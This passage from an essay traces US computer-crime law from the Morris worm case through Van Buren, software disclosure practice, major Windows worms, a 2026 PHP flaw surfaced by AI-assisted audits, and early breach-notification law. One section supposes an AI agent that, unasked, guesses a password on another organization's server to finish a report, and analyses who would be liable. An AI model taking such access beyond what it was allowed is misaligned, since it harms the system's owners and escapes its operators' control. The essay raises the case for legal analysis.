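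Prosecutors eventually charged Morris with the damage felony, and a jury convicted him. In May 1990 the trial court sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service, a $10,050 fine and the cost of his supervision. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, upheld the conviction in March 1991.

The statute punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization and thereby causes damage. Morris first argued that "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the access. He did not deny that he meant the worm to enter other people's computers, but said he had not meant to stop anyone from using them.

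The government replied that a comma separated the two phrases. The Second Circuit, in *United States v. Morris* (1991), did not think the comma settled the matter, so it compared the 1986 wording with the 1984 wording. The 1984 version used "knowingly" before both the access and the harm. In 1986 Congress changed the word to "intentionally" and used it only before the access. Congress said it made the change to protect people who get into someone else's files by mistake, a reason that concerns access rather than damage. The court concluded that prosecutors had to prove only that Morris intended the access.

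Morris had some good evidence on his side. The Senate committee had described the offense as aimed at people who "intentionally alter, damage, or destroy" data, and the House committee had called it a "malicious damage" felony. The judges dismissed this as "some isolated language", which seems too quick, since these were the committees' own descriptions of the offense. The change in wording still supports the judges' reading, but the case was closer than their opinion suggests. Morris had conceded that he was guilty of the misdemeanor of trespassing in government computers, so the dispute was over whether damage he may not have wanted could make the offense a felony.

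His second argument concerned authorization. He had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, and those accounts allowed him to send mail and look up users on other machines. He said that he had therefore only exceeded his authorized access, which the damage offense did not cover. The judges gave several reasons for rejecting this:

- Morris had not used the mail and finger programs for their "intended function". He had sent no mail and looked up no users, but had used flaws in the programs to get into computers.
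- The worm also guessed passwords, and it spread to computers where he had no account.
- Permission to use one federal interest computer did not carry over to others. The Senate committee had given the example of a Labor Department employee who breaks into an FBI computer.

Morris also complained that the trial judge had not defined "authorization" for the jury. The appeals court held that the word was in common use and had no technical or ambiguous meaning. That was reasonable in his case, because he had guessed strangers' passwords, but courts disagreed about the word's meaning for the next thirty years.

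The ruling made intruders responsible for damage they had not intended. Although this was harsh in principle, Morris received no prison time for disrupting thousands of computers, an offense with a maximum sentence of five years.

### The laws that followed the worm

Two bills in 1989 tried to close the gaps the worm had revealed. The Computer Virus Eradication Act (H.R. 55) would have made it a crime to insert commands into a program knowing that they might cause loss or endanger users, or to pass such a program to an unsuspecting recipient. The Computer Protection Act (H.R. 287) would have prohibited knowing and willful sabotage of a computer system. Both would also have let victims sue, but Congress passed neither.

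Some of what the bills proposed became law in 1994, when an amendment prohibited sending harmful code with intent to cause damage. It also created a lesser offense for doing so with reckless disregard of a substantial risk, and gave victims a right to sue. The amendment came six years after the worm, well outside the two years in which Birkland looked for an event's effects, but the bills' dates make a link to the worm plausible.

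In 1996 Congress revised the damage offense again, partly to settle the question Morris had raised. It created one offense for causing damage intentionally, a second for intruders who cause it recklessly, and a misdemeanor for intruders who cause it without being reckless. Cornell's investigators had accused Morris of "reckless disregard" of the consequences, so he would probably have fallen into the second category. This was an improvement, because the penalty now depended on how blameworthy the intruder was for the damage as well as on the damage itself.

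Other amendments made the law much broader. Until 1996, the offense of obtaining information from private companies' computers covered only financial and credit records. According to *CFAA Background*, by the defense lawyers' association NACDL, Congress then extended the offense to any information if the conduct involved an interstate or foreign communication, even if the person only read it. In 2008, Congress expanded the definition of "protected computers" to include any computer whose use affects interstate commerce.

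Orin Kerr, a law professor who had prosecuted CFAA cases at the Justice Department, told a House subcommittee in the *Written Statement of Orin S. Kerr* (2013) that almost any use of a computer now involved obtaining information from a protected computer. The definition of "protected computer" might even cover some toasters and coffeemakers. Whether someone had committed a federal crime therefore depended almost entirely on authorization, which the law did not define. The 1986 committee had deliberately avoided a law this broad.

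### The 1990 prosecutions

While Morris's case was in the courts, the Secret Service and federal prosecutors were pursuing a loose network of young hackers. One of them, Robert Riggs, had copied a document about the emergency 911 telephone system from a computer at BellSouth, a telephone company. Craig Neidorf, a college student who edited the electronic newsletter *Phrack*, published an edited version of the document.

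BellSouth valued the document at $79,449. Prosecutors feared it could help someone disrupt emergency calls and charged Neidorf mainly with wire fraud and transporting stolen property. At his trial in July 1990, the defense showed that anyone could order similar information from a telephone company's catalog for about $13. The government dropped the charges within days.

The prosecutors had some good reasons to investigate. Riggs had broken into BellSouth's computers and later pleaded guilty, and disrupting emergency calls could lead to deaths. But they had accepted BellSouth's valuation without checking whether the information was already public. Neidorf had not broken into anything, and his defense cost him about $100,000.

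The same document led the Secret Service to raid Steve Jackson Games, a publisher of role-playing games in Texas, in March 1990. One of its employees ran an electronic bulletin board where agents believed they would find a copy. They took the company's computers, including one that held the draft of a game about hackers, and kept them for months. Nobody at the company faced charges, and in 1993 a federal judge awarded it and some of its bulletin board's users about $50,000 in damages, plus legal costs.

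These cases helped persuade John Perry Barlow, Mitch Kapor and John Gilmore to found the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) in July 1990 to defend civil liberties on computer networks. The cases show real excesses, but they are weak evidence against the CFAA itself. The case against Neidorf depended mainly on older fraud and theft laws, and the trouble at Steve Jackson Games came from an overbroad search, so a better-drafted computer crime statute would probably not have prevented either.

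### Aaron Swartz

The case against Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist, depended heavily on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). In 2010 and 2011, Swartz used MIT's network to download millions of articles from JSTOR, a digital library of academic journals. According to the indictment, he kept changing his computer's network identity to get around attempts to block him, and eventually connected a laptop directly to the network in a wiring closet. JSTOR responded to the downloads by cutting off all of MIT for several days.

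Federal prosecutors charged Aaron Swartz with thirteen felonies under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and the wire fraud statute. The charges carried a theoretical maximum of decades in prison. Swartz killed himself in January 2013, before trial, and prosecutors dismissed the case.

Carmen Ortiz, the US attorney in charge of the office, had argued that taking data with a computer command was as much stealing as taking property with a crowbar. After Swartz's death, she said her office had never intended to seek the maximum penalty and had offered to recommend six months in a low-security prison if he pleaded guilty. Critics replied that Swartz had not sought to make money and that JSTOR had settled with him and did not want a prosecution. Representative Zoe Lofgren said the CFAA and the wire fraud law were so broad that they let prosecutors bring disproportionate charges.

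The critics have the better argument about punishment. If six months was the right sentence, charges that carried possible decades in prison are hard to justify, except as a way to make a trial too risky for the defendant. Morris had received probation after his worm disrupted research centers and military sites across the country.

The argument that Swartz committed no crime is weaker. Aaron's Law, a bill Lofgren proposed, would have stopped prosecutors from treating a breach of a website's terms of service as a crime, but Congress did not pass it. Kerr proposed limiting the CFAA to people who circumvent technological barriers without permission. If the indictment was accurate, Swartz evaded several such barriers, so he might have been guilty even under this narrower rule. Shorter maximum sentences would have helped him more than a better definition of authorization.

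### Terms of service and *Van Buren*

A better definition of unauthorized access mattered more to people who broke a written rule without getting past any barrier. In 2008 prosecutors charged Lori Drew over a fake MySpace profile that she and others had used to deceive a girl, who later killed herself. No law clearly covered the harm, so prosecutors argued that breaking MySpace's terms of service was unauthorized access. A judge threw out the conviction in 2009 because that theory would have made the law far too broad.

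Kerr illustrated the problem with a hypothetical blog whose owner allows only people who plan to vote Republican to read it. On the Justice Department's theory, a Democrat who read the blog anyway would have committed a federal crime. Prosecutors were unlikely to bring that case, but the theory would in effect have let website owners write criminal law.

Appeals courts disagreed about whether the law covered employees who misused their access to a computer. In 2010 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the conviction of a Social Security Administration employee who had looked people up in its database for personal reasons. Two years later the Ninth Circuit held that the law covered only people who got around technological barriers, not those who misused information they were allowed to see.

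The Supreme Court took up the question in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police officer in Georgia, had searched a license plate database in return for money, in what turned out to be an FBI sting. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. A trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

In June 2021 the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three. Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* quotes Justice Amy Coney Barrett describing "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter a computer system, and either can or cannot enter a particular area within it, such as a folder or database. Someone allowed to enter an area does not violate this part of the law by using what is there for a bad purpose. Mann writes in *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of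 computer-fraud law* that the decision firmly rejected the Justice Department's broad interpretation.

Barrett also warned that the government's reading would make criminals of "millions of otherwise law-abiding citizens". The government had replied that its charging policy would prevent this, but according to Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law*, the Court did not accept that answer.

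Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito, dissented. He argued that permission to use property usually depends on the purpose. For example, a valet may park a customer's car but may not take it for a joyride. This is a fair account of how people normally talk about permission, and it explains why Van Buren's conduct seems wrong. But selling police information can be a crime for other reasons, and a general rule about purpose would also cover employees who check sports scores at work.

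The Court did not fully explain what counts as a gate. A Lawfare analysis suggests, based on a footnote in the opinion, that the test may depend on authentication, such as a password check. That would fit the password guessing in *Morris*. It is less clear how the test would apply to a website that has no password but whose owner has told a particular person to stay away.

### Good-faith security research

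Unclear limits on authorized access are a particular problem for security researchers, who often look for vulnerabilities in other people's systems. In May 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research. The policy protects people who access a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a flaw, who take care to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to make products and their users safer. It does not cover someone who demands money to keep a flaw secret.

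This addressed a problem that Cornell's investigators noticed in 1989, when they found no clear rules on what Morris should have done about the flaws he knew of. Lawyers debated the policy that November in the Federalist Society's *Recent DOJ Policy for Charging Cases* (2022). But it is only an instruction to federal prosecutors. The department can withdraw it, and it does not bind state prosecutors or companies that want to sue. The Supreme Court had declined to rely on this kind of assurance a year earlier.

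Congress has not changed the law's central wording. EFF's *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025) welcomed the court rulings and the changes in federal policy but still called the law outdated and vague.

### Intent when software chooses the act

Every defendant in these cases either chose the actions directly or wrote the program that carried them out. Morris chose the worm's methods and designed it to use them on any computer it could reach, though he did not select each one it entered. The jury readily found that he intended the access.

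Computer intrusion law is harder to apply to an AI agent. Suppose a company asks an agent to compile a report, and the agent guesses a password on another organization's server to get some missing data. Nobody at the company told it to do this or expected it to. The access is clearly unauthorized, but the law requires a person who intended it. The U.S. Senate committee wrote in 1986 that an intentional result must be a person's "conscious objective", and the people at the company wanted only a report. Prosecutors cannot charge the agent, because it is not a legal person.

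The offense of reckless damage applies only to someone who intentionally gained access, and the offense of sending harmful code requires intent to cause damage. A company could therefore be reckless about whether its agent might break into other people's computers and still commit neither offense.

The law does cover some uses of agents. A person who orders an agent to break into a computer is in much the same legal position as Morris. The committee also expected people who enter a system by mistake to leave at once, and thought that staying deliberately should be a crime. By the same reasoning, an operator who discovers that an agent has broken in and lets it continue may be guilty from then on. The case is harder when an operator knows that agents occasionally break into systems and takes few precautions, but hopes that no break-in will happen.

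Congress could make reckless access a crime, but a broadly worded offense could also catch people who carelessly open the wrong file. Congress chose the word "intentionally" in 1986 to protect such people.

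## Web exploits, worms and how software makers handle flaws

Criminal law dealt with people who exploited a flaw but put no duty on the company that had shipped the flawed software. In the 1990s, no US authority could order a software maker to fix a vulnerability. Software makers changed how they handled flaws mainly because researchers published them, and later because worms kept hitting their customers.

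### Netscape's random numbers and the first bug bounty

In 1995 Netscape Navigator was the most popular web browser, and shops that wanted to take card payments online relied on its encryption. That September Goldberg and Wagner, two PhD students at the University of California, Berkeley, broke that encryption. *Randomness and the Netscape Browser* traced the weakness to the way Navigator chose its secret keys.

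Navigator made each key with a pseudorandom number generator, which turns a starting value called the seed into numbers that look random. Anyone who knows the seed can use the same procedure to get the same key. On Unix computers, Navigator built the seed from the time of day and two process numbers, which the operating system assigns to running programs. An attacker with an account on the same computer could look up the process numbers and learn the time to the nearest second by watching network traffic. Only the microseconds were left to guess, so there were one million possible seeds. An attacker elsewhere also had to guess the process numbers, but the seed still had at most 47 unpredictable bits, or about 140 trillion possibilities. The American version of Navigator was advertised as having 128-bit keys, which nobody could have guessed by trying them all.

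Goldberg had been discussing the problem publicly for nearly three weeks. In *Netscape's RNG* (Goldberg, 1995), a 29 August message to a mailing list for cryptography enthusiasts, he described examining the generator with a debugger. The finished attack took 25 seconds, according to *Community ConneXion Offers Reward for Exposing Encryption Flaws* (sameer, 1995), a press release from a small internet provider in Berkeley.

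On 25 September, about a week after the attack became public, Netscape promised to release a free test version of the fix that Wednesday. The announcement, *Security Update news release* (Weinstein, 1995), also covered a stack overflow, the type of flaw that the Morris worm had used against the finger program seven years earlier. Netscape had designed its original generator in private, but on the same day its employee Taher ElGamal asked outside experts to check the new seed. His message, *Random seed* (ElGamal, 1995), reached Bugtraq, a mailing list where people published security flaws.

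On 10 October Netscape announced rewards for people who found bugs in the test version of Navigator 2.0, in a press release preserved in *Bugs Bounty* (1995). The Associated Press reported in *Bag A Bad Bug For Bucks* that a severe security flaw earned $1,000 and a smaller bug a choice of Netscape merchandise.

The encryption break probably explains the timing of the bounty, but Netscape did not invent the idea. Three weeks earlier, Community ConneXion had offered its own incentive for finding flaws in supposedly secure software, and the computer scientist Donald Knuth had long paid readers who found errors in his books. The practice also spread slowly after 1995, which suggests that the Netscape incident did not establish it. Mozilla, which inherited Netscape's code, started a lasting program in 2004, Google followed in 2010 and Microsoft in 2013.

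### Running programs from strangers

Navigator 2.0 also ran applets, small programs that came with a web page and were written in Sun Microsystems' Java language. The browser ran them in a restricted area called a sandbox, where they could not read the user's files and could open network connections only to the server they came from.

In *Java Security*, Dean, Felten and Wallach (1996) reported a significant number of flaws in these protections. One attack used the domain name system, which translates computer names into numerical addresses. An attacker who controlled a domain could reply that its name belonged to both the attacker's own server and a machine inside the victim's company. The browser then let the applet connect to both, even though a firewall protected the company's machine from outsiders. Another attack used an error in how Java checked programs before running them. The error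 let an applet take over the component that loaded new code, pass off one kind of data as another, and eventually run any instruction.

The Princeton researchers blamed some of the flaws on programming mistakes and others on unexpected interactions between browser features. Their follow-up, *Java Security* (1997), also examined Microsoft's Internet Explorer. It found weaknesses in the design of the Java language too, which a vendor cannot remove with a quick patch.

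Microsoft's rival system, ActiveX, had no sandbox. A program written for it, known as a control, could do anything the user could do. Microsoft relied on digital signatures to identify a control's publisher and on users to decide whether to trust that publisher.

In early 1997 members of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker association, demonstrated on television what a hostile control could do. It looked for Quicken, a personal finance program, and added a transfer to the program's queue of payments to the bank. The next time the user paid bills online, Quicken sent the extra transfer along with the others, and the user approved the whole batch by typing the usual codes. The control did not need to steal a password or break encryption, because the bank received a properly authorized order.

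Microsoft replied that the control was unsigned and that Internet Explorer's normal settings would have warned the user. But a signature would not have made the control harmless. In 1996 the programmer Fred McLain had obtained a valid signature for a control that shut down the user's computer. The signature helped people find out whom to blame, but only after they had run the program.

Browser makers developed three design rules in this period:

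- **The same-origin policy.** A script may read a page's contents only if the script and the page come from the same origin, meaning the same protocol, host name and port number. Netscape introduced this rule in Navigator 2, along with the scripting language JavaScript. It keeps a script on a gossip site from reading a bank statement open in another window. It does not stop the gossip site from making the browser send the bank a request under the user's login, so web developers had to add other defenses against forged requests.
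- **Restricted execution.** The browser gives a stranger's program few powers by default. At first this was all or nothing. Wallach, Balfanz and colleagues, in *Extensible Security Architectures for Java*, observed that such systems generally held every program to one restrictive policy. They compared ways of granting particular permissions. In one method, the system traces the chain of functions that led to a risky request and allows it only if a trusted function has explicitly turned on the necessary privilege.
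- **Signed code.** The browser checks who published a program and whether anyone has changed it since. Navigator 4.0 combined signatures with specific permissions. *Politeness Pays as Secure Java Asks for Privileges* (1996) gives the example of a game that could save its high scores to the hard drive but could not read the user's bank statement.

These rules had different causes. Java had a sandbox before anyone at Princeton attacked it, so the attacks can only have led to repairs. The finer permissions in Navigator 4.0 are more likely to have been a response to the attacks, since Wallach helped find the holes and then worked on the new design. But that design drew on more than twenty years of earlier research, which fits Kingdon's view that the solution usually exists before the crisis. The sandbox and the same-origin policy were better suited to the harm than signatures were, because they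 did not require users to judge a stranger's honesty.

### Whether to publish a flaw

Goldberg and Wagner published their attack before Netscape had a fix, and many security professionals thought this was irresponsible. In its early years, CERT reported flaws to the vendor in confidence and generally waited for a patch before publishing an advisory. It set no deadline, so a vendor could leave a flaw unfixed for as long as it remained secret. The patch delays after the Morris worm had already shown that fixes could take a long time.

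Scott Chasin founded Bugtraq in 1993 for people who had lost patience with this arrangement. Its members practiced full disclosure, publishing the details of a flaw and often a working exploit. They argued that attackers probably knew about many flaws already, that administrators could not protect themselves against flaws they didn't know about, and that vendors fixed flaws faster when embarrassed. Critics replied that most attackers could not find flaws themselves and that published exploits gave them the means to attack. Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, made this case in an October 2001 essay, blaming "information anarchy" for that summer's worms.

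Both sides had reasonable arguments, and the compromise was to keep flaws secret for a limited time so that vendors could fix them. In 2000 a researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy published a policy giving vendors five working days to respond. The same year, CERT announced that it would normally publish flaws after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed. This practice became known as responsible disclosure. Vendors and researchers each thought the other side irresponsible, so it was later called coordinated disclosure. In 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software and gives them 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it.

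Coordination also required common names for flaws. In the 1990s each vendor and security company had its own name for a flaw, so an administrator could not easily tell whether two warnings referred to the same problem. In 1999 the research organization Mitre began the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, or CVE, which assigns each publicly known flaw a number. The list started with 321 entries. Vendors, researchers and response teams can all use a CVE number to refer to the same flaw, though the number does not include instructions for fixing it.

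Economists later studied whether publishing a flaw makes vendors patch it faster. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Ashish Arora and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT and the security company SecurityFocus to estimate that disclosure multiplied the chance of a patch appearing at any given moment by nearly two and a half. Vendors patched severe flaws sooner than minor ones, and open-source projects were faster than companies that kept their code secret.

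Disclosure can speed up patching and still increase the harm done before the patch. If a vendor takes 100 days on average to patch a secret flaw, and disclosure makes a patch two and a half times as likely each day, the average wait falls to 40 days. But attackers know about the flaw for those 40 days. Publishing at once reduces the harm before the patch only if it makes attacks less than two and a half times as frequent.

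Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, studied attacks on honeypots, computers that researchers deliberately expose to record intrusions. On average, flaws attracted more attacks once they were public and patched than while they were secret. Releasing a patch for an unpublished flaw caused a spike in attacks, because attackers could study the patch to learn what it fixed.

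The evidence therefore favors disclosure deadlines over immediate publication or indefinite secrecy. The threat of publication pushes the vendor to fix the flaw, and the delay gives it time to do so before attackers can use the published details. Customers still have to install the patch to be protected.

### Code Red, Nimda, Slammer and Blaster

Four worms showed how poor that assumption was. All of them attacked Microsoft software, and Microsoft had already patched the flaws they used.

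| Worm | Outbreak | Patch available from | Computers infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 19 July 2001 | 18 June 2001 | About 359,000 |
| Nimda | 18 September 2001 | October 2000, for its main web server flaw | No reliable count |
| Slammer | 25 January 2003 | 24 July 2002 | At least 75,000 |
| Blaster | 11 August 2003 | 16 July 2003 | At least 8 million, by Microsoft's count |

Code Red infected computers that ran Microsoft's web server. Its first version, which appeared on 13 July, chose its targets with a random number generator that always began from the same seed. Every copy therefore tried the same list of addresses, and the worm spread slowly. Six days later somebody released a version with a varying seed. David Moore and colleagues at CAIDA, a research group in San Diego that monitors internet traffic, found that it infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours, roughly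 a hundred times the more careful estimates for the Morris worm.

Nimda spread in several ways, including through email attachments, shared folders, infected web pages and back doors left by a successor to Code Red. Much of this spread happened inside company networks, where outside monitors could not count the infections.

Slammer attacked Microsoft's database software. The worm was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet, so an infected computer could send out copies without waiting for replies. Moore and colleagues found that the number of infected machines initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Network congestion slowed the spread, but it was still too fast for any response team to distribute advice in time. Slammer had no code to damage files, but its traffic disrupted cash machines, airline bookings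 and an emergency call center in Washington state.

Blaster reached ordinary home computers, which it could infect as soon as they connected to the internet. Outside observers first estimated hundreds of thousands of infections. Microsoft based its much higher figure on the number of computers on which its removal tool had run, so that figure includes later infections as well as those from the first outbreak.

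Both sides of the disclosure debate could cite these worms as evidence. Slammer's author had borrowed from sample code that David Litchfield, who discovered the flaw, presented at a conference after the patch came out. Litchfield later had doubts about publishing such code. The Polish group that found the flaw Blaster exploited withheld its own exploit, but this delayed attackers very little once they had a patch to study. Others published an exploit within about ten days of the patch.

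Many victims had reasons other than carelessness for not installing the patches. Some administrators did not know they had anything to patch, because Windows 2000 Server installed the web server by default and other companies built Microsoft's database engine into their own products. Even Microsoft had left some of its own machines unpatched when Slammer arrived.

### Microsoft's change of practice

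On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, told all employees in a memo that security should take priority over new features whenever the two conflicted. The Code Red and Nimda worms probably explain most of the timing, since the research firm Gartner had advised companies hit by both to consider other web servers. Before the memo, Microsoft already had an internal program to find flaws in Windows, and it had announced help for customers with patches in October 2001. Because of the worms, people who already wanted more secure software gained Gates's support.

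In February Microsoft stopped developing new Windows features. About 8,500 people took security training and then reviewed existing code. This took roughly two months instead of the planned one, and Microsoft estimated the cost at $100 million. Windows Server 2003, which came out the following year, no longer installed the web server by default.

The review missed a flaw in Windows Server 2003 that Blaster later exploited, and Blaster led to further changes. In October 2003 Microsoft began to release most patches on a fixed day each month so that administrators could plan for them. The schedule also let attackers plan to compare the old and new versions of a program and work out what had changed. In 2004 Microsoft made its Security Development Lifecycle mandatory for most products. It requires developers to list possible attacks on a product before writing it, avoid functions that often cause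 memory errors, test the program with malformed input, and pass a security review before release.

The most important change for home users came in August 2004 with Service Pack 2 for Windows XP. It turned on the system's existing firewall, a filter that blocks unwanted connections, which most people had never done themselves. It also pressed users to accept automatic updates. A firewall turned on by default before Blaster spread would have protected most home computers from it. It would not have stopped Code Red, because a web server has to accept connections from strangers. The burden on users was modest, though some programs stopped working until their makers or users adjusted them.

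Microsoft's own figures show an improvement. It issued 24 critical or important security bulletins for Windows Server 2003 in its first year, compared with 62 for Windows 2000. It also counted 66 vulnerabilities in Windows Vista's first year and 119 in Windows XP's. Microsoft is not an ideal judge of its own security program because it wants credit for it, and such counts also depend on how many people are looking for flaws and how the vendor groups them.

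The timing of the worms is better evidence. Windows had five very large worm outbreaks between July 2001 and May 2004, ending with Sasser. The next of similar size, Conficker, came in November 2008, more than four years after Service Pack 2. If large worms had kept arriving independently at the earlier rate, the chance of such a long gap would have been less than one in a thousand. At half that rate, it would have been about 2%.

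Other changes may also have reduced large worm outbreaks. Criminals were learning to make money from infected computers, so they had less reason to cause noisy outbreaks, and more homes had routers that blocked incoming connections. But the newer design of Windows XP with Service Pack 2 evidently made some difference, because Zotob, a smaller worm of August 2005, mainly infected Windows 2000 and could not use the same remote attack on the newer system. Slow patching remained a problem, and Conficker later infected millions of computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched the month before the worm appeared.

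### The PHP emergency of October 2026

In October 2026, a serious flaw in PHP put the rules for disclosure to an unusually hard test. A project with a few core developers maintains PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. An outside audit in 2024 led one of those developers to the first signs of the flaw. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains why nobody fixed it for two years.

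PHP limits how much memory each web request can use. When a request reached the limit, PHP stopped whatever it was doing, sometimes halfway through building a data structure. Later code could then treat the unfinished structure as complete and corrupt memory. The security team suspected that someone might exploit this but could not find a way. Every possible fix risked breaking existing websites, creating new ways to crash them, or forcing changes to many third-party extensions. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so work stopped and restarted for months, a delay the PHP Foundation called "a structural failure".

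On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began to audit PHP under an OpenAI program that uses AI to find flaws in widely used software. On 11 August it reported a problem that an attacker could use to take control of a server without logging in. OpenAI reported the same root cause that day, and the security company Wiz reported another form of the attack on 24 August. These reports covered two related flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell.

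According to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, OpenAI said that AI had found the flaws before attackers did. That is fair for the working exploits, but a person had noticed the underlying problem two years earlier. The AI-assisted audits mainly proved that the problem was dangerous, which ended the argument over whether a fix was worth its drawbacks.

The fix then had to reach website owners through many other organizations. Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, explains that the PHP project publishes only source code, which distributors such as Debian and Red Hat turn into the packages people install. Firewall companies such as Cloudflare also needed time to write rules that would protect sites whose owners patched late. Close to 100 vendors eventually knew about the vulnerabilities and agreed to keep them secret until Thursday 22 October.

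They missed that date by two days. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes several leaks on 20 October. The first to get wide attention was an anonymous forum post, through screenshots. Tom's Hardware reported in *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* that the poster later said they had not known of any restrictions. Calif published a video of its exploit by mistake. Another security company, watchTowr, confirmed the flaws and posted their CVE numbers. The PHP team brought the release forward to 14:00 UTC on 21 October.

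Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-built software packages, did not wait even for that and published fixed versions at 07:41, more than six hours early. Barnes (2026) describes the dispute in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said other vendors had confirmed attacks, much of the secret information was already public, and the usual guidelines allow early release once attacks begin. Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, replied that people had only been probing for the flaw and that nobody had confirmed a successful exploit.

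Other evidence supports part of each account. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October. But an attempt may fail, and the Foundation found no working exploit in circulation before the release. Chainguard's customers were protected six hours before most PHP users could install the fix, and attackers could use that time to study it. Barnes thinks releasing it early was the wrong decision. That seems right on the available evidence, because few embargoes on important software would last if probing were enough to end them.

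According to Lorenc, a researcher told Chainguard on 16 October only that something was coming in PHP, and the company found the flaw that night by giving an AI model a basic prompt. A long embargo makes sense if outsiders are unlikely to find the flaw in the meantime, but here a hint was enough. The case is weaker evidence that outsiders would find such a flaw without a hint. Calif and OpenAI were working under the same program, and an earlier scan of PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos does not seem to have revealed the danger.

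The leaks also spread bad advice. Daubois found that the rumors were right about the urgency, but the most widely shared protective setting worked only against the less serious of the two flaws. None of the write-ups Daubois read mentioned the official advisory's first recommendation for the main flaw. A partial leak does a poor job of helping administrators protect themselves, which is what full disclosure is supposed to do.

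*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. Mass attack activity began soon after the patches came out, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). Still, *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) concluded nine days later that mass hacking had largely not happened. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The limited hacking does not settle that question, because the shutdowns, firewall rules and hurried patching may have prevented more.

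In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) compares the episode to the domain name system flaw that Dan Kaminsky found in 2008, when many vendors also prepared patches in secret. That secret also leaked, but about two weeks after the patches came out. Moussouris expects more disclosures on this scale as AI tools examine the same basic software.

On 16 November two organizations shortened their disclosure deadlines. Anthropic cut its window from 90 days to 30 for high-severity and critical flaws and to 45 for the rest (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). Project Zero will allow 60 days from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028, according to Arghire (*Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*, 2026). Anthropic presented its change as a response to AI-enabled discovery in general. The PHP emergency may have hastened both decisions, but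 faster discovery is probably the main cause.

PHP could not have met a 30-day deadline. The release came 71 days after Calif's report, within the old 90-day limit. The developers did not open their proposed fix for review until day 45, and it eventually changed 390 files. The fix was still incomplete. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one of seven critical patches in November completed an earlier PHP2Shell fix. A strict 30-day rule would have forced the team to choose between publishing an unpatched flaw and releasing a hasty repair. The shorter deadlines are better suited to a company that can assign more engineers than to a small project whose security team has also had to sort through more than 100 invalid, duplicate or unreproducible reports since July.

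Deadlines also do not help the owners of old software. Greig cites an estimate by Cisco's security researchers that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might never receive a patch.

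## Data breaches and the duty to tell those affected

Disclosure deadlines can help protect a software maker's customers from future break-ins, but they don't help people whose records have already been copied. Until July 2003, no American state had a general law requiring organizations to tell these people, and many organizations kept quiet. California passed the first such law after an intruder broke into one of the state's computers.

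### The California payroll break-in

On 5 April 2002 an intruder entered a server at the Stephen P. Teale Data Center, which held payroll records and Social Security numbers for about 265,000 state employees. Staff noticed the break-in during routine maintenance on 7 May. The employees heard about it on 21 May, more than six weeks after it happened.

*California's Database Breach Notification Security Act* (Skinner, 2003) describes some basic failures. The server the intruder entered sat outside the center's firewall, and it lacked a necessary patch that staff had installed on the other server with payroll data. The center's director said it might never be completely clear whether the data was safe. Someone in Germany tried to get into one employee's bank accounts, and someone tried to change the address on another's credit card account, but nobody could prove a link to the break-in.

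The idea of a duty to notify was slightly older. Joseph Simitian described its origin in a talk published in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Security Breach Notification Six Years Later* (2009). In February 2002, as a new member of the State Assembly, he was preparing a bill on website privacy policies and had already dropped breach notices from the plan as too ambitious. Less than 48 hours before the deadline for new bills, Deirdre Mulligan, a lawyer at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested putting them back. Another adviser agreed, partly because the provision could serve as a bargaining chip. The bill later passed the Assembly with 41 of 80 votes, the minimum needed.

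All 120 state legislators were among the employees who received the letter about the break-in. Senator Steve Peace, who chaired the Senate's privacy committee, wanted a bill on notices too, so he and Simitian put identical wording into two existing bills. Peace's was SB 1386. Plural Policy's *SB 1386*, a record of the bill's progress, gives its introduction date as 12 February, but Peace replaced the text in June, so the date does not show that the bill covered notices before the break-in. Simitian's original bill is better evidence of whether notices were proposed before then. In August SB 1386 passed the Assembly 78 to 0 and the Senate 39 to 0.

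The idea predated the break-in by about six weeks, but the break-in probably explains why a provision that one adviser had expected to trade away became law with no floor votes against it.

### What SB 1386 required

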